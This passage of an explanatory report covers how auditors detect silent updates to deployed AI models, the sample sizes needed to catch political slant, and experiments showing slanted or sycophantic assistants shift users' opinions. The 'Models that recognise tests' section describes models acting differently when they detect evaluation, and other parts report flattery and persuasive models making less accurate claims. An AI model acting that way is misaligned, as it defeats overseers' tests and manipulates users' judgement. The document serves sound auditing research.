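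Part of that imbalance arises because companies that mainly host open-weight models ran 152 of the 189 endpoints. But their endpoints also had a higher rate of suspected changes, with 34 in about 31.5 years of combined tracking, or roughly one per endpoint per year. Endpoints run by OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure had three in 11.3 years, about a quarter of that rate. None of the three was on OpenAI's own endpoints, which were tracked for a combined 6.9 years. This is modest evidence that OpenAI's API models stay fixed as promised, but it is still compatible with a true rate of about one change per endpoint every two and a half years.

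No provider confirmed any of the changes. Lambda and Nebius, two hosting companies, declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks, another hosting company, did not reply. Some of the 37 changes may have come from new hardware or software rather than new models.

### Testing without the probabilities

Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many providers, return log probabilities. Providers can also make log probabilities harder to use. In September 2025, OpenAI ruled out one-token queries to GPT‑4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API, by requiring at least 16 tokens of output.

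*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduced a way to check whether two sources serve the same model using only the text of their answers. The test takes a set of answers from each source to the same prompts and counts the substitutions needed to turn one answer into another. If answers from different sets are further apart than answers within the same set, the sources probably differ. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting the alterations that Gao and colleagues tried. In the summer of 2024 they applied it to 31 endpoints offering Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that did not match those from the weights Meta had published.

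That comparison was possible because Meta had released a copy to check against. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* describes a newer method that also needs an authentic copy, running on the tester's own computer. Nobody outside OpenAI has a copy of the model behind ChatGPT, so outsiders can only compare today's answers with earlier ones. Model equality testing can do this too, but it is less sensitive to small changes, and hourly checks cost about $146 a year.

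Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found a cheaper method that also works from text alone. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. The model then nearly always writes its most likely token, so most prompts give the same first word before and after a small update. But for some prompts, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and the model writes each about half the time. A tiny change to the weights breaks the tie, and the model starts writing only one of them.

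To find tied prompts, the researchers sent many very short prompts three times each and kept those that gave more than one answer. They found at least one on 78% of 131 endpoints. They then recorded 50 answers to each of five tied prompts, and collected three new answers to each whenever they checked for a change.

Three answers is a very small sample. If two words are equally likely, an unchanged model will give the same word all three times in one test out of four. But this will happen on five independent prompts at once in only about one test in 1,000, and the researchers flagged a live change only if it lasted at least four days. Hourly monitoring this way would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT‑4.1's prices, about a thirtieth of the cost of the best rival text-only method at similar accuracy.

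A study that monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days flagged possible changes in eight. One of these has been publicly confirmed. The hosting company Together AI recorded in its changelog that it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model on 29 January. Developers who kept using the old name without reading the changelog would have been getting answers from a model they had not chosen.

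### What an alarm leaves out

A shift in the probabilities after the letter "x" looks much the same whether the provider has fixed a safety problem, bought new chips or trained the model to favour a political party. Chauvin and colleagues recommend using the monitor as a cheap first check that prompts a closer investigation. To check for political slant, investigators would compare the model's new answers to political questions with answers saved before the alarm.

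The monitors also watch APIs, but most people use an app, which can have a different system prompt. In May 2025, an edit to the prompt for Grok's account on X made it bring up South Africa. Someone monitoring xAI's API would probably have missed it.

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) measured how far replies from the API and ChatGPT can differ. They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which another AI model played a trusting user drawn to conspiracies, odd theories or signs from the universe. Half went through the API, using OpenAI's aliases for the models in ChatGPT. For the other half, research assistants copied each message into ChatGPT by hand. Two people graded every reply for bad behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, and good behaviour, such as suggesting professional help.

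GPT‑4o scored 12.7 points of bad behaviour per turn through the API but 7.4 in the app, where it suggested help about 40 times as often. GPT‑5 differed less and behaved slightly worse in the app, so researchers cannot apply a standard correction to API results. Each combination had only 14 conversations, but the gap for GPT‑4o is so large that chance is unlikely to explain it.

### How many answers a slant test needs

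Suppose researchers ask an assistant political questions before and after an update, and classify each answer as leaning left or right. Let $p$ be the share that leans right, averaged over the two versions, and $d$ the shift they want to detect. With $n$ independent answers from each version, the difference between the two observed shares has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At the usual 5% significance level, the researchers report a shift only if the observed difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true shift were exactly that size, they would miss it half the time. To catch it 80% of the time, the true shift has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Setting $d$ equal to 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors and solving for $n$ gives

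$$n=\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

| Shift to detect | Answers needed per version if about half lean right | Answers needed per version if about a tenth lean right |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 392 | 141 |
| 5 percentage points | 1,568 | 564 |
| 2 percentage points | 9,800 | 3,528 |
| 1 percentage point | 39,200 | 14,112 |

Detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many answers, so a test that compares a new version only with the previous one could miss each of several small shifts in a row.

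Researchers with API access can afford large samples. At $12 per million output tokens, the GPT‑4.1 price that Chauvin and colleagues used, 39,200 answers of 300 tokens each cost about $140. Testing the app by hand is much slower. A person asking one question a minute for eight hours a day would need just over three days to collect 1,568 answers and 82 days to collect 39,200. The first version of GPT‑6 Luna was the default for ChatGPT's free users for only three weeks, which was long enough for one person to check it for a five-point shift but not for a one-point shift.

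### Repeated questions, faulty judges and single topics

The formula assumes that the answers are independent. Asking one question 1,568 times measures the slant on that question precisely but says almost nothing about others. Rewording helps less than it may seem to, because a model that leans right on one wording probably leans right on the next. If each question has $m$ versions whose answers have a correlation of $\rho$, the researchers need

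$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

times as many answers. With six wordings and a correlation of 0.4, that is three times as many, or about 4,700 for a five-point shift. They can recover some of this loss by asking both versions exactly the same questions, since a question that always draws right-leaning answers then affects both sides equally.

Researchers also have to classify the answers, and when there are thousands they usually use another AI model. If that model sorts answers into two categories and gets one in ten wrong at random, a real shift of five percentage points looks like a shift of four, and the researchers need about 2,450 answers from each version to detect it.

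A bias in the judge matters less if it is the same for both versions of the assistant. If the judge wrongly labels a tenth of neutral answers left-leaning both before and after the update, the error largely cancels when researchers subtract one result from the other. It does not cancel if the judge is better at recognising one side. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that AI models often labelled neutral news articles left-leaning, and that they correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. If an update turned 5% of an assistant's neutral answers into far-left ones, a judge with those rates would detect about one percentage point of the change. It would detect only a tenth of a point of an equal move to the far right. A judge may do better at comparing two answers than at labelling news articles,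 but researchers should test it on known examples from both sides.

The judge may also be a commercial model, and its provider may update it between the two tests. Researchers would then mistake a change in the judge for a change in the assistant. They can avoid this by keeping all the answers and regrading both sets with one fixed judge.

An overall average can also hide a shift in one topic. Suppose a test covers 20 topics equally and an update moves only the answers on immigration, by 10 points. The average moves by half a point, which takes about 157,000 answers per version to detect. Testing each topic separately takes far fewer answers but requires a stricter threshold, because 20 independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. If researchers divide the 5% equally among the topics, they need about 750 answers per topic, or 15,000 in total, from each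 version to detect a 10-point shift in any topic.

But this only works for topics the researchers thought to include. A test of 20 national issues could miss a slant on one candidate in a local election.

### Kaplan's calibrated test

Few studies of changes in models' behaviour state how small a change they could have detected. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 18 October 2026) proposes treating a test for such changes like a laboratory scale, which technicians check against itself and against known weights before they trust it. The paper concerns harmful tendencies rather than political slant, but the statistical problem is the same.

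The main set has 30 questions, each in six wordings, about whether a model would decline opportunities to gain more resources or influence than its task requires. To check the test, Kaplan had every version of a model answer everything twice. Because each version was compared with itself, the true difference between the two rounds was zero. The measured difference was consistent with zero in 38 of 40 cases, about what chance would produce.

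Kaplan trained copies of two small open-weight models on 6,000 medical questions. Some copies were given only correct answers, while in others a fixed share of the answers, from 1% to 100%, was subtly harmful. Training on harmful medical advice is known to make models behave worse on unrelated subjects too, so a larger share of harmful answers should produce a larger change in behaviour.

The smallest shift the test could reliably detect was 2.8 standard errors, as in the formula above. That was about three percentage points for a model that gave the acceptable answer 95% of the time, and about 6.5 to 11 points for models whose answers varied more. Most of the noise came from the models' own randomness and only 2% to 16% from the AI judge, so asking more questions would have improved precision more than finding a better judge.

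One of the models, Qwen3.5‑9B, can reason step by step before it answers, and Kaplan tested it with this feature on and off. The table shows how many percentage points lower its rate of acceptable answers was than that of a copy trained only on correct advice.

| Harmful share of the training data | Change with reasoning on | Change with reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
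| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

At 75%, someone who tested the model only with reasoning on would have detected no change, although the same weights with reasoning off gave the acceptable answer 30 percentage points less often. About 256 tokens of reasoning, roughly a paragraph or two, was enough to hide most of the shift.

The cause is uncertain. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may mainly have changed how the model answers without reasoning. Reasoning may also let the model's earlier safety training take effect again. The model did not seem to be scheming, since fewer than 2% of replies combined unacceptable reasoning with an acceptable answer.

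If political slant behaves similarly, someone who audits only ChatGPT's reasoning modes could miss a slant in the quick answers. It may not, since Kaplan tested only two small models, changed them on purpose and did not study any provider's updates. The result is still a good reason to run a slant test in both modes, which doubles the number of answers. A single average across subjects would also have been misleading here, because in a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behaviour, the score on seeking resources fell by about 18 points while the overall score did not clearly move.

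### ChatGPT tested twice

Chen, Zaharia and Zou made an early attempt to measure changes in ChatGPT's models by comparing the March and June 2023 versions of GPT‑3.5 and GPT‑4. They found large changes on several tasks. As Kaplan notes, they also reported how often a version's answer changed when they repeated a question (2.8% and 7.0%), so readers could compare the changes between versions with this ordinary variation. The versions had different dates in their names, so the study showed that updates can change a model a lot but did not show that OpenAI had changed one secretly.

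In early October 2025, Kirgis and colleagues used the API to repeat part of SpiralBench, a benchmark of delusional conversations that had been run on GPT‑5 in mid-August. Both tests used the alias gpt‑5‑chat‑latest, the same 14 opening messages and an AI grader. In August, bad behaviour outweighed good by about ten to one, but by October the good outweighed the bad. GPT‑4o's results were roughly the same both times, so a difference in how the two teams ran the test is unlikely to explain the reversal.

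Fourteen conversations were enough to detect the change because it was so large. The reversal may have come from OpenAI's 3 October update to ChatGPT's default model, which was meant to make it respond better to people in distress. The alias may already have pointed to the new version when the researchers ran their tests. If so, the change was deliberate and an improvement. But anyone who cited the August results in October would have been badly wrong about how the model behaved, and could not have known from its name that it had changed.

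### Would users notice?

The best evidence on how people perceive slant comes from the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall. They showed Americans pairs of answers to political questions, without naming the models, and asked how each answer leaned. The study collected 180,126 judgements from 10,007 people on 24 models and 30 topics, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

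Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. On 18 of the 30 questions, people saw almost every model's answer as left-leaning, according to Stanford's business school. They rated Google's models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. If only Republicans had seen a lean to the left, their own politics might have explained it. The agreement between the parties makes that explanation less likely, but it doesn't prove that the answers were biased, since both parties can share a mistaken idea of where the middle is.

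The researchers also added a short instruction to be neutral. Raters, especially Republicans, then saw less of a lean to the left. So changing a sentence or so in a model's instructions can alter its apparent slant enough for a large group of people to detect it.

Slant was much easier to detect in this study than it would be in everyday use, because the participants knew to look for it and had another answer to compare with. The researchers could also combine everyone's judgements. Suppose people can pick the more slanted of two answers 55% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Across 180,126 independent judgements, that five-point advantage is about 42 standard errors, far too large to be chance. But each participant made only about 18 judgements, and would get about ten right instead of nine. One person would need nearly 800 comparisons to show reliably that they were doing better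 than chance.

An ordinary user has no such comparisons. A user might ask ten political questions before an update and ten after it, remember every answer and judge each one perfectly. By the formula above, that user could reliably detect only a shift of about 63 percentage points, such as from 19% of answers leaning right to 82%. Most people keep no such record, so they would do worse.

Users sometimes notice much smaller changes that affect every answer, as GPT‑5's cooler manner did, but a political slant appears in far fewer answers. The study of perceived slant dates from the spring of 2025, and no comparable experiment has tested whether people spontaneously notice when an assistant's politics change between updates. The calculation above suggests that they would miss a shift of 5 or 10 points unless they compared their answers with each other.

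### Personalised answers

Many users have given their assistant custom instructions or let it remember earlier chats, but a researcher with a fresh account sees only what a new user would see. Kirgis and colleagues used temporary chats so that one conversation would not affect the next. This made their results easier to compare, but they could not test the effect of memory, which they suspect makes delusional conversations worse.

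Political slant can also change for some groups of users and not others, as it did between Grok 3 and Grok 4.3, so a tester who revealed no political views might miss it. To detect a five-point shift among both liberals and conservatives, researchers would need to simulate users from both groups and collect about 1,570 answers per version for each group. Testing for differences by age, country and subscription plan as well would multiply the number of answers needed. Researchers could also miss a change during an A/B test, because their accounts may not be among those that receive the new version.

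Personalisation also makes it harder for users to notice a change. Two friends who get different political answers may attribute the difference to their settings or past conversations, even if an update caused it.

### Models that recognise tests

A more serious problem is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Both AI judges in Kaplan's study rated the questions about 6 out of 7 for how much they looked like test questions. On between 11% and 15% of the questions, the unmodified Qwen model mentioned in its reasoning being tested.

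There was no sign that the models' recognising tests distorted the results. Answers to the questions that looked most like tests shifted at least as much as answers to the others, and the condition in which the model mentioned testing most often, on 75% of questions, showed no shift. But nobody had trained these models to hide anything. In other work, researchers have trained a model to behave differently when it detects an evaluation, and one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on Claude Opus 4.6's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the tests. A model deliberately trained to have a political slant could answer survey-style questions evenly and show the slant only in ordinary conversations.

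The provider can recognise tests, because hardly any real user sends the letter "x" every hour and asks for a single token. A company that wanted to hide an update could send those requests to the old model. Chauvin and colleagues argue that this would be risky, because it could create inconsistencies elsewhere and would be embarrassing if someone found out. A company's terms of service may also restrict automated testing of its app.

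The best protection is to use questions that look like real ones, ideally taken from conversations volunteers have agreed to share, and to send them from ordinary accounts at irregular times. These questions vary more than those in a tidy survey, so researchers usually need more answers to detect the same shift. Kaplan had no sample of real users' questions to compare with the test questions.

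## What a slanted assistant does to users' opinions

Most users would probably not notice a shift of 5 or 10 percentage points in an assistant's political answers. Experiments have shown that a strong slant can change people's minds even when they don't notice it, at least for a short time. The effect of a slight slant is much less certain, because nobody seems to have tested one directly.

### Writing with a slanted assistant

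Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues ran an early test in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), asking 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had a writing assistant, built on GPT‑3, that offered to finish their sentences. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

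In a survey straight after the task, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The favourable assistant moved opinions by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19. If opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.2 standard deviations takes someone from the middle to beyond about 58% of people. The task took about six minutes. By comparison, seven weeks on X's algorithmic feed moved opinions by 0.12 standard deviations.

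Few participants noticed the slant. The assistant's suggestions seemed unbalanced to 10% of those who already agreed with it and 30% of those who disagreed. If the same holds for a slanted update, most complaints will come from the side it disfavours, and the provider may dismiss them as partisan.

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two follow-up experiments by Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Those whose assistant favoured testing ended up almost half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than those who wrote alone. About 30% of the people with the assistant accepted none of its words, but their opinions shifted too. Another group, who read a list of the assistant's arguments before writing, shifted less, so new information cannot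 be the whole explanation.

Jakesch and colleagues had not recorded people's opinions before the task, so in the second experiment the researchers asked 1,097 people for their views weeks in advance, then had them write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The views of people with a slanted assistant moved towards its position, while the control group's views did not move.

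The researchers told some participants about the slant before they wrote and others straight afterwards, but neither warning reduced the shift in their opinions. Roughly three-quarters of the participants who had an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible explanation. It found that people who write with an opinionated assistant put less effort into recalling their own ideas and more into judging and developing the assistant's. A user who rejects every suggestion may still have spent five minutes thinking about one side's arguments.

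These experiments measured opinions only in the short term, and the slants were strong. In the 2023 study, raters judged that 86% of the assistant's complete sentences supported the intended side.

### Asking a slanted chatbot

Most people use ChatGPT by asking it questions. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested something closer to this in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*. They assigned each of 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT‑3.5, without telling them. Participants could ask whatever they liked, and exchanged about five messages with the model on average.

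In the first task, participants learned about obscure political topics, such as covenant marriage, a type of marriage that is harder to end. Four in five participants began by asking what the topic was, and only about 6% asked for the model's opinion. On topics that conservatives usually support, the conservative model made Democrats more supportive than the neutral model did, and the liberal model made members of both parties less supportive. On topics that liberals usually support, the conservative model reduced support in both parties.

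The liberal model had no more effect on those liberal topics than the neutral one, because the neutral model also moved both parties towards the liberal position. An assistant that refuses to take sides can still move opinions, so the effect of an update that adds a slant is the difference between how the old and new versions change users' opinions.

In the second task, participants played a mayor dividing money between public safety, education, veterans and welfare. They showed their plan to the model, discussed it and then submitted a final version. Democrats who talked to the conservative model cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal model raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6. Participants were also more willing to seek advice than in the first task, and 48% asked the model for its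 opinion.

The three models used much the same persuasive techniques, such as appeals to values and authority, but the conservative model emphasised safety more and the liberal one emphasised fairness more. Neither emphasis required false statements, so a provider that checked only the accuracy of its assistant's answers could miss this kind of slant.

Fisher and colleagues asked people who had used a slanted model whether it was biased, and 54% said it probably or definitely was. These people had moved towards the model's position about as much as those who did not notice the bias. This finding is weak because only about 25 people from each party spotted the bias in each slanted model. The 54% is also hard to interpret without knowing how many people said the same of the neutral model. The autocomplete experiment provides better evidence that awareness offers little protection, because the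 researchers chose at random whom to warn, and the warnings failed.

### People prefer the flattering answer

Sycophancy can affect people's judgement even though it does not push a whole population towards one side. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people who discussed personal conflicts with a sycophantic model were less willing to take steps to repair the conflict than people who used a less agreeable one.

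A further analysis suggests this happened because the sycophantic model's answers were less likely to mention the other person in the dispute or consider their point of view. A user who describes only their own side of a quarrel is therefore more likely to get an answer that also leaves out the other side. The effect appeared across a broad range of people, not only those who are vulnerable or know little about technology.

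Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic model's answers higher in quality, trusted it more and were more likely to say they would use it again. Users in OpenAI's A/B test of the April 2025 update also liked the updated model and came back to it. Ratings could also mislead a provider about political slant. If 70% of an assistant's users leaned one way politically, an update slanted the same way might well raise its average rating, and the provider could conclude that the model had improved.

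### Models told to persuade

The largest experiments on AI and opinions used models that openly tried to persuade people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models, which argued for an assigned position. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. In a typical condition, participants' agreement with the position was 9.4 points higher, on a scale of 0 to 100, than that of people who had no such conversation.

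Models were most persuasive when they supplied many facts and figures. Each additional checkable claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than a point. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested two versions of GPT‑4o, one from August 2024 and one from 27 March 2025, the date of the update that some reports blame for the first signs of flattery. The later version was 3.5 points more persuasive, and the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 points lower. The researchers attribute the difference to post-training. The gain in persuasiveness was larger than they would expect from training a model with 100 times as much computing power. So an update can increase the effect of any slant an assistant already has, even if its name and political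 lean stay the same.

Some of the same researchers compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). The AI beat professional canvassers and elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. It moved opinions by about 14 points, compared with 8.3 for the debaters, but its advantage disappeared when the researchers made it write at a human's speed and length. In the last experiment, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to charity after a conversation. The AI raised donations by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7, so its influence extended beyond survey answers.

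People's sense that their AI partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were wrong.

Much of the effect faded. In 2025, between 36% and 42% of GPT‑4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, when the researchers contacted people again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (plausible range 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

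### From persuasion to a slight tilt

The figures of 9 and 14 points are not reliable estimates of a slanted update's effect, because a model told to persuade argues for one side throughout. In the 2026 experiments, such a model made about 37 checkable claims in a typical conversation. An assistant with a slight tilt might answer a question about rent control with five favourable facts and three unfavourable ones, where the previous version gave four of each.

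The two sets of experiments give very different estimates for that answer. If opposing facts cancel out, two extra claims remain on one side, and at 0.30 points per claim they would move the reader by 0.6 points. But in 2026, slowing the AI down cut its claims from 37 to 12 and its effect only from about 14 points to about 10, so the first few claims seem to count for more than later ones. If each halving of the number of claims reduces the effect by the same amount, two claims would still move the reader by about 3 points. Both estimates extrapolate well beyond what anyone has tested.

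The real effect could be smaller because participants were paid to spend 9 to 14 minutes on an assigned political issue, while an ordinary user may read one answer and leave. On the other hand, someone arguing with a chatbot can see that its answers are meant to change their mind, while someone who asks it to explain rent control may have no reason to be on guard. The slanted writing assistants didn't openly argue, yet they shifted users' opinions by up to an eighth of the scale, about as much as the models that did. People who raise a political question themselves may also be more undecided than those who were assigned a topic.

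### How many people might change sides

A rough calculation shows how these uncertainties combine. Suppose 50 million voters in one country use the same assistant, and an update gives it a slight slant on an issue that the country will soon vote on. The number who change sides because of it is

$$U\times a\times s\times r$$

where

- $U$ is the number of voters who use the assistant;
- $a$ is the share of them who ask about the issue while the slant lasts;
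- $s$ is the average shift among those who ask, as a fraction of the opinion scale;
- $r$ is the share of that shift that remains on the day of the vote.

This estimate counts each person once, however often they ask. It also assumes that people vote according to their opinions and that those opinions are spread evenly, so that moving everyone one point on a 100-point scale takes 1% of them across the middle. In the first case, the slant lasts three days and ends a month before the vote. In the second, it lasts a year and ends on the day of the vote.

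The calculation assumes an average shift of 1 point, which is between the two estimates above and nearer the lower one. Persuasion experiments suggest that about 40% of a shift remains after a month. For the year-long slant, the calculation uses 25%, because some people would have asked recently and others many months earlier. The shares of users who ask are guesses. The ranges in brackets are also judgements, and the "result" columns show the effect of varying one assumption at a time.

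| Assumption | Three days | Result | One year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters who use the assistant | 50 million (40–60 million) | 480–720 | 50 million (40–60 million) | 20,000–30,000 |
| Share who ask about the issue | 0.3% (0.03–3%) | 60–6,000 | 20% (5–50%) | 6,250–62,500 |
| Average shift | 1 point (0.1–5) | 60–3,000 | 1 point (0.1–5) | 2,500–125,000 |
| Share that remains | 40% (20–60%) | 300–900 | 25% (10–40%) | 10,000–40,000 |
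| **All middle values** | | **600** | | **25,000** |

For the three-day slant, the share of users who ask is the most important unknown, because a single news story could multiply it many times. Over a year that share matters less, since most people who would ever ask have probably done so, and the result depends mainly on how far a slightly slanted answer moves someone's opinion. A year of slant leads about 200 people to change sides if every assumption is at its lowest value, and 600,000 if every assumption is at its highest.

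Providers could narrow the first of these unknowns by counting how many users ask about an issue. Researchers could narrow the second by randomly assigning volunteers to an assistant that gives five facts for one side and three for the other, instead of one that argues for a single side.

When a slant occurs can matter more than how long it lasts. If the three days came immediately before the vote, perhaps 3% of users would ask about the vote, and nearly all of the shift in their opinions might remain when they voted. The slant would then cause about 15,000 people to switch sides, more than half as many as in the whole year.

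### How much would this matter?

Sceptics can point out that even these figures are small. In this example, 25,000 people are one in 2,000 of the voters who use the assistant. Family, television and the candidates themselves presumably affect those voters' opinions much more. Hackenburg and colleagues doubted in 2025 that many people would choose to have long political conversations with an AI outside a paid survey. In their 2026 paper, they added that the number of people a message reaches often matters more than how persuasive it is.

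The shift also fades quickly. If a shift of 1 point fades at the rate seen in 2026, about 0.15 points will remain after ten months. Competing sources may be part of the reason, since participants presumably kept reading the news and talking to other people during those months. If so, the 0.15 figure already reflects some of that competition, and reducing it further for competing sources would count their effect twice.

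One reply is that some contests are extremely close. Mor Naaman, who worked on the autocomplete experiments, told Science News that to change an election's outcome "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania". The year-long slant's total of 25,000 people is larger, but they would be spread over the whole country. About 4% of Americans live in Pennsylvania, so if the imaginary country had the same proportions, only about 1,000 of the 25,000 would live there. Even a total of 600,000 would include only about 24,000 Pennsylvanians. A slight slant could still decide a nearly tied national referendum, but deciding a particular state would take a much stronger slant or a contest closer than Naaman's example.

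Repeated exposure is a better reason for concern, because the calculation leaves it out. Suppose someone asks about the issue every month for a year, and each answer moves their opinion a full point. If each shift fades smoothly at the rates above, to about 40% of its original size after one month and 15% after ten, the person ends the year about 3 points from where they started. The total shift may be smaller, since later answers may repeat earlier arguments. The autocomplete researchers did not test whether the effects of repeated use add up.

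Rival campaigns and newspapers partly offset one another's influence. If an assistant has the same slant with all its users, the effects do not cancel out, and rival assistants would offset them only if they leaned the other way.

A slant can also reach people who never ask an assistant about politics. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute had models from several companies turn people's comments on contested subjects into better social media posts. According to the institute's *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds*, the models shifted the views expressed even when told to preserve the meaning. Most leaned the same way, for example towards gun control and against the death penalty. In simulations based on real networks of users on X and Facebook, these small changes accumulated and gradually shifted opinion. The simulations' assumptions may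 make users easier to influence than they really are, so this shows only that such a spread is possible.

The same researchers recreated the feature that lets X users ask Grok to explain a post, and tested it on posts about abortion. Grok was more supportive of posts against abortion than of posts for abortion rights. The researchers then removed X's instructions one at a time and traced the imbalance to one line, an instruction to "challenge mainstream narratives if necessary". The line does not mention abortion, so a reviewer could easily have approved it before release without expecting it to affect how Grok responded to posts on that subject.

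## Sudden and gradual slant compared

A slant's effect depends partly on how long it lasts. The known changes to assistants and feeds lasted from a few hours to several years. Times in the table run from the start of each change.

| Change | Who it affected | First public notice | Acknowledgement | Reversal | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's ranking formula, January 2018 | Everyone with a Facebook feed | Announced at once, but its side effects stayed private for 3 years 8 months | Company disputed the criticism | Partial, after about 2 years | Leaked memos |
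| Alleged boost to Musk's posts on X, February 2023 | Everyone on X | Days | Musk denied it | Unknown | Employees talked to a newsletter |
| Grok told to ignore critical sources, February 2025 | People who asked about Musk, Trump and misinformation | A week at most | A week at most | A week at most | A user got hold of the prompt |
| GPT‑4o's milder flattery, March 2025 | Users of ChatGPT's default model | About 4 weeks | 1 month | 19 weeks, when GPT‑5 replaced it | The arrival of a worse version |
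| GPT‑4o's heavy flattery, April 2025 | Users of ChatGPT's default model | 1 day | 1 day | 5 days | Absurd compliments, widely shared |
| Grok's "white genocide" replies, May 2025 | People who tagged Grok on X | Hours | About 2 days | Hours | Off-topic public replies |
| Grok's deliberate prompt edits, May to July 2025 | People who used Grok on X | Measured about 2 months after the last edits | Musk promised some of them in advance | Partial | Reporters tested the old prompts |
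| Grok's antisemitic replies, July 2025 | People who tagged Grok on X | Within a day | Within a day | 16 hours | Public posts praising Hitler |
| Three faults in Claude, August 2025 | Misrouting hit 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | Days, as scattered complaints | 5 weeks | 6 weeks | Poor answers and stray characters |
| GPT‑5 replaces GPT‑4o, August 2025 | Nearly all ChatGPT users | Hours | 1 day | 2 to 3 days for Plus subscribers, never for free users | A colder manner and missing models |

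### Why some changes came to light within a day

Four of these changes became public within about a day. Grok's replies about South Africa were off topic, its praise of Hitler was shocking and GPT‑4o's compliments were absurd, so one screenshot was enough to show strangers that something was wrong. GPT‑5's faults were less striking, but its manner irritated people who had talked to GPT‑4o every day. In all four cases, people could see on social media that others were getting the same kind of replies.

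People discovered most of the slower cases because they had more to examine than the assistant's answers, such as a leaked prompt, an employee's account or a set of old prompts to test. GPT‑4o's milder flattery drew wide complaint only after OpenAI had released a version that flattered users more.

The table can include only changes that somebody noticed, so it doesn't show that people catch most changes quickly. Suppose companies make 100 changes that affect political answers. Ten are conspicuous, and users spot all of them within two days. The other 90 are slight, and only five are ever discovered. A list of known cases would have 15 entries, two-thirds of them caught within two days, although users caught only 10% of all the changes that quickly.

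### What a daily record found

Researchers can partly avoid this problem by asking the same questions on a fixed schedule, whether or not anyone has complained. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, did this for 30 days before the 2026 US midterm elections. Twice a day he asked chatbots from Mistral, Google and Anthropic, through their ordinary chat pages, to score 40 actions of the last four US administrations from −5 to +5 by their effect on Americans over 50 years. He also asked them about 15 hypothetical reforms.

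In that month he found three changes in the services behind the chat pages. On 27 September Mistral moved his account to a new interface, whose most visible difference was a renamed option. The average strength of Mistral's verdicts, ignoring their direction, fell from 3.20 to 2.50, and its stated confidence fell from 4.05 to 2.92 out of 5. Mistral mentioned the new interface in its release notes but did not specify in its documentation which model was behind it.

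On six days in September, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote longer comments and rated the reforms as less beneficial, though its verdicts on the presidents changed little. The only other sign of a change was that it gave a different date when asked how recent its knowledge was.

There were even fewer clues to the change in Claude Opus 5. On five days between 15 and 21 September, it was more neutral about all four administrations. At one of its two settings, it gave a score of zero 8.0% of the time, compared with 0.3% on the other days before 22 September. The length of its comments and the knowledge date it reported stayed the same. The episode ended on the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5, and Vasilyev could not find the cause. He chose the five days after seeing the data, which may exaggerate the change, but there was also a clear difference between all the days before the release and all the days after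 it.

None of the three changes was an obvious shift towards one party. But the chatbots had scored the Obama and Biden administrations positively and both Trump administrations negatively, so milder scores also narrowed the gap between the parties. Three changes in one month among only four models suggest that such changes are fairly common, although one person's accounts over 30 days are a small sample.

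### A sudden slant before a vote

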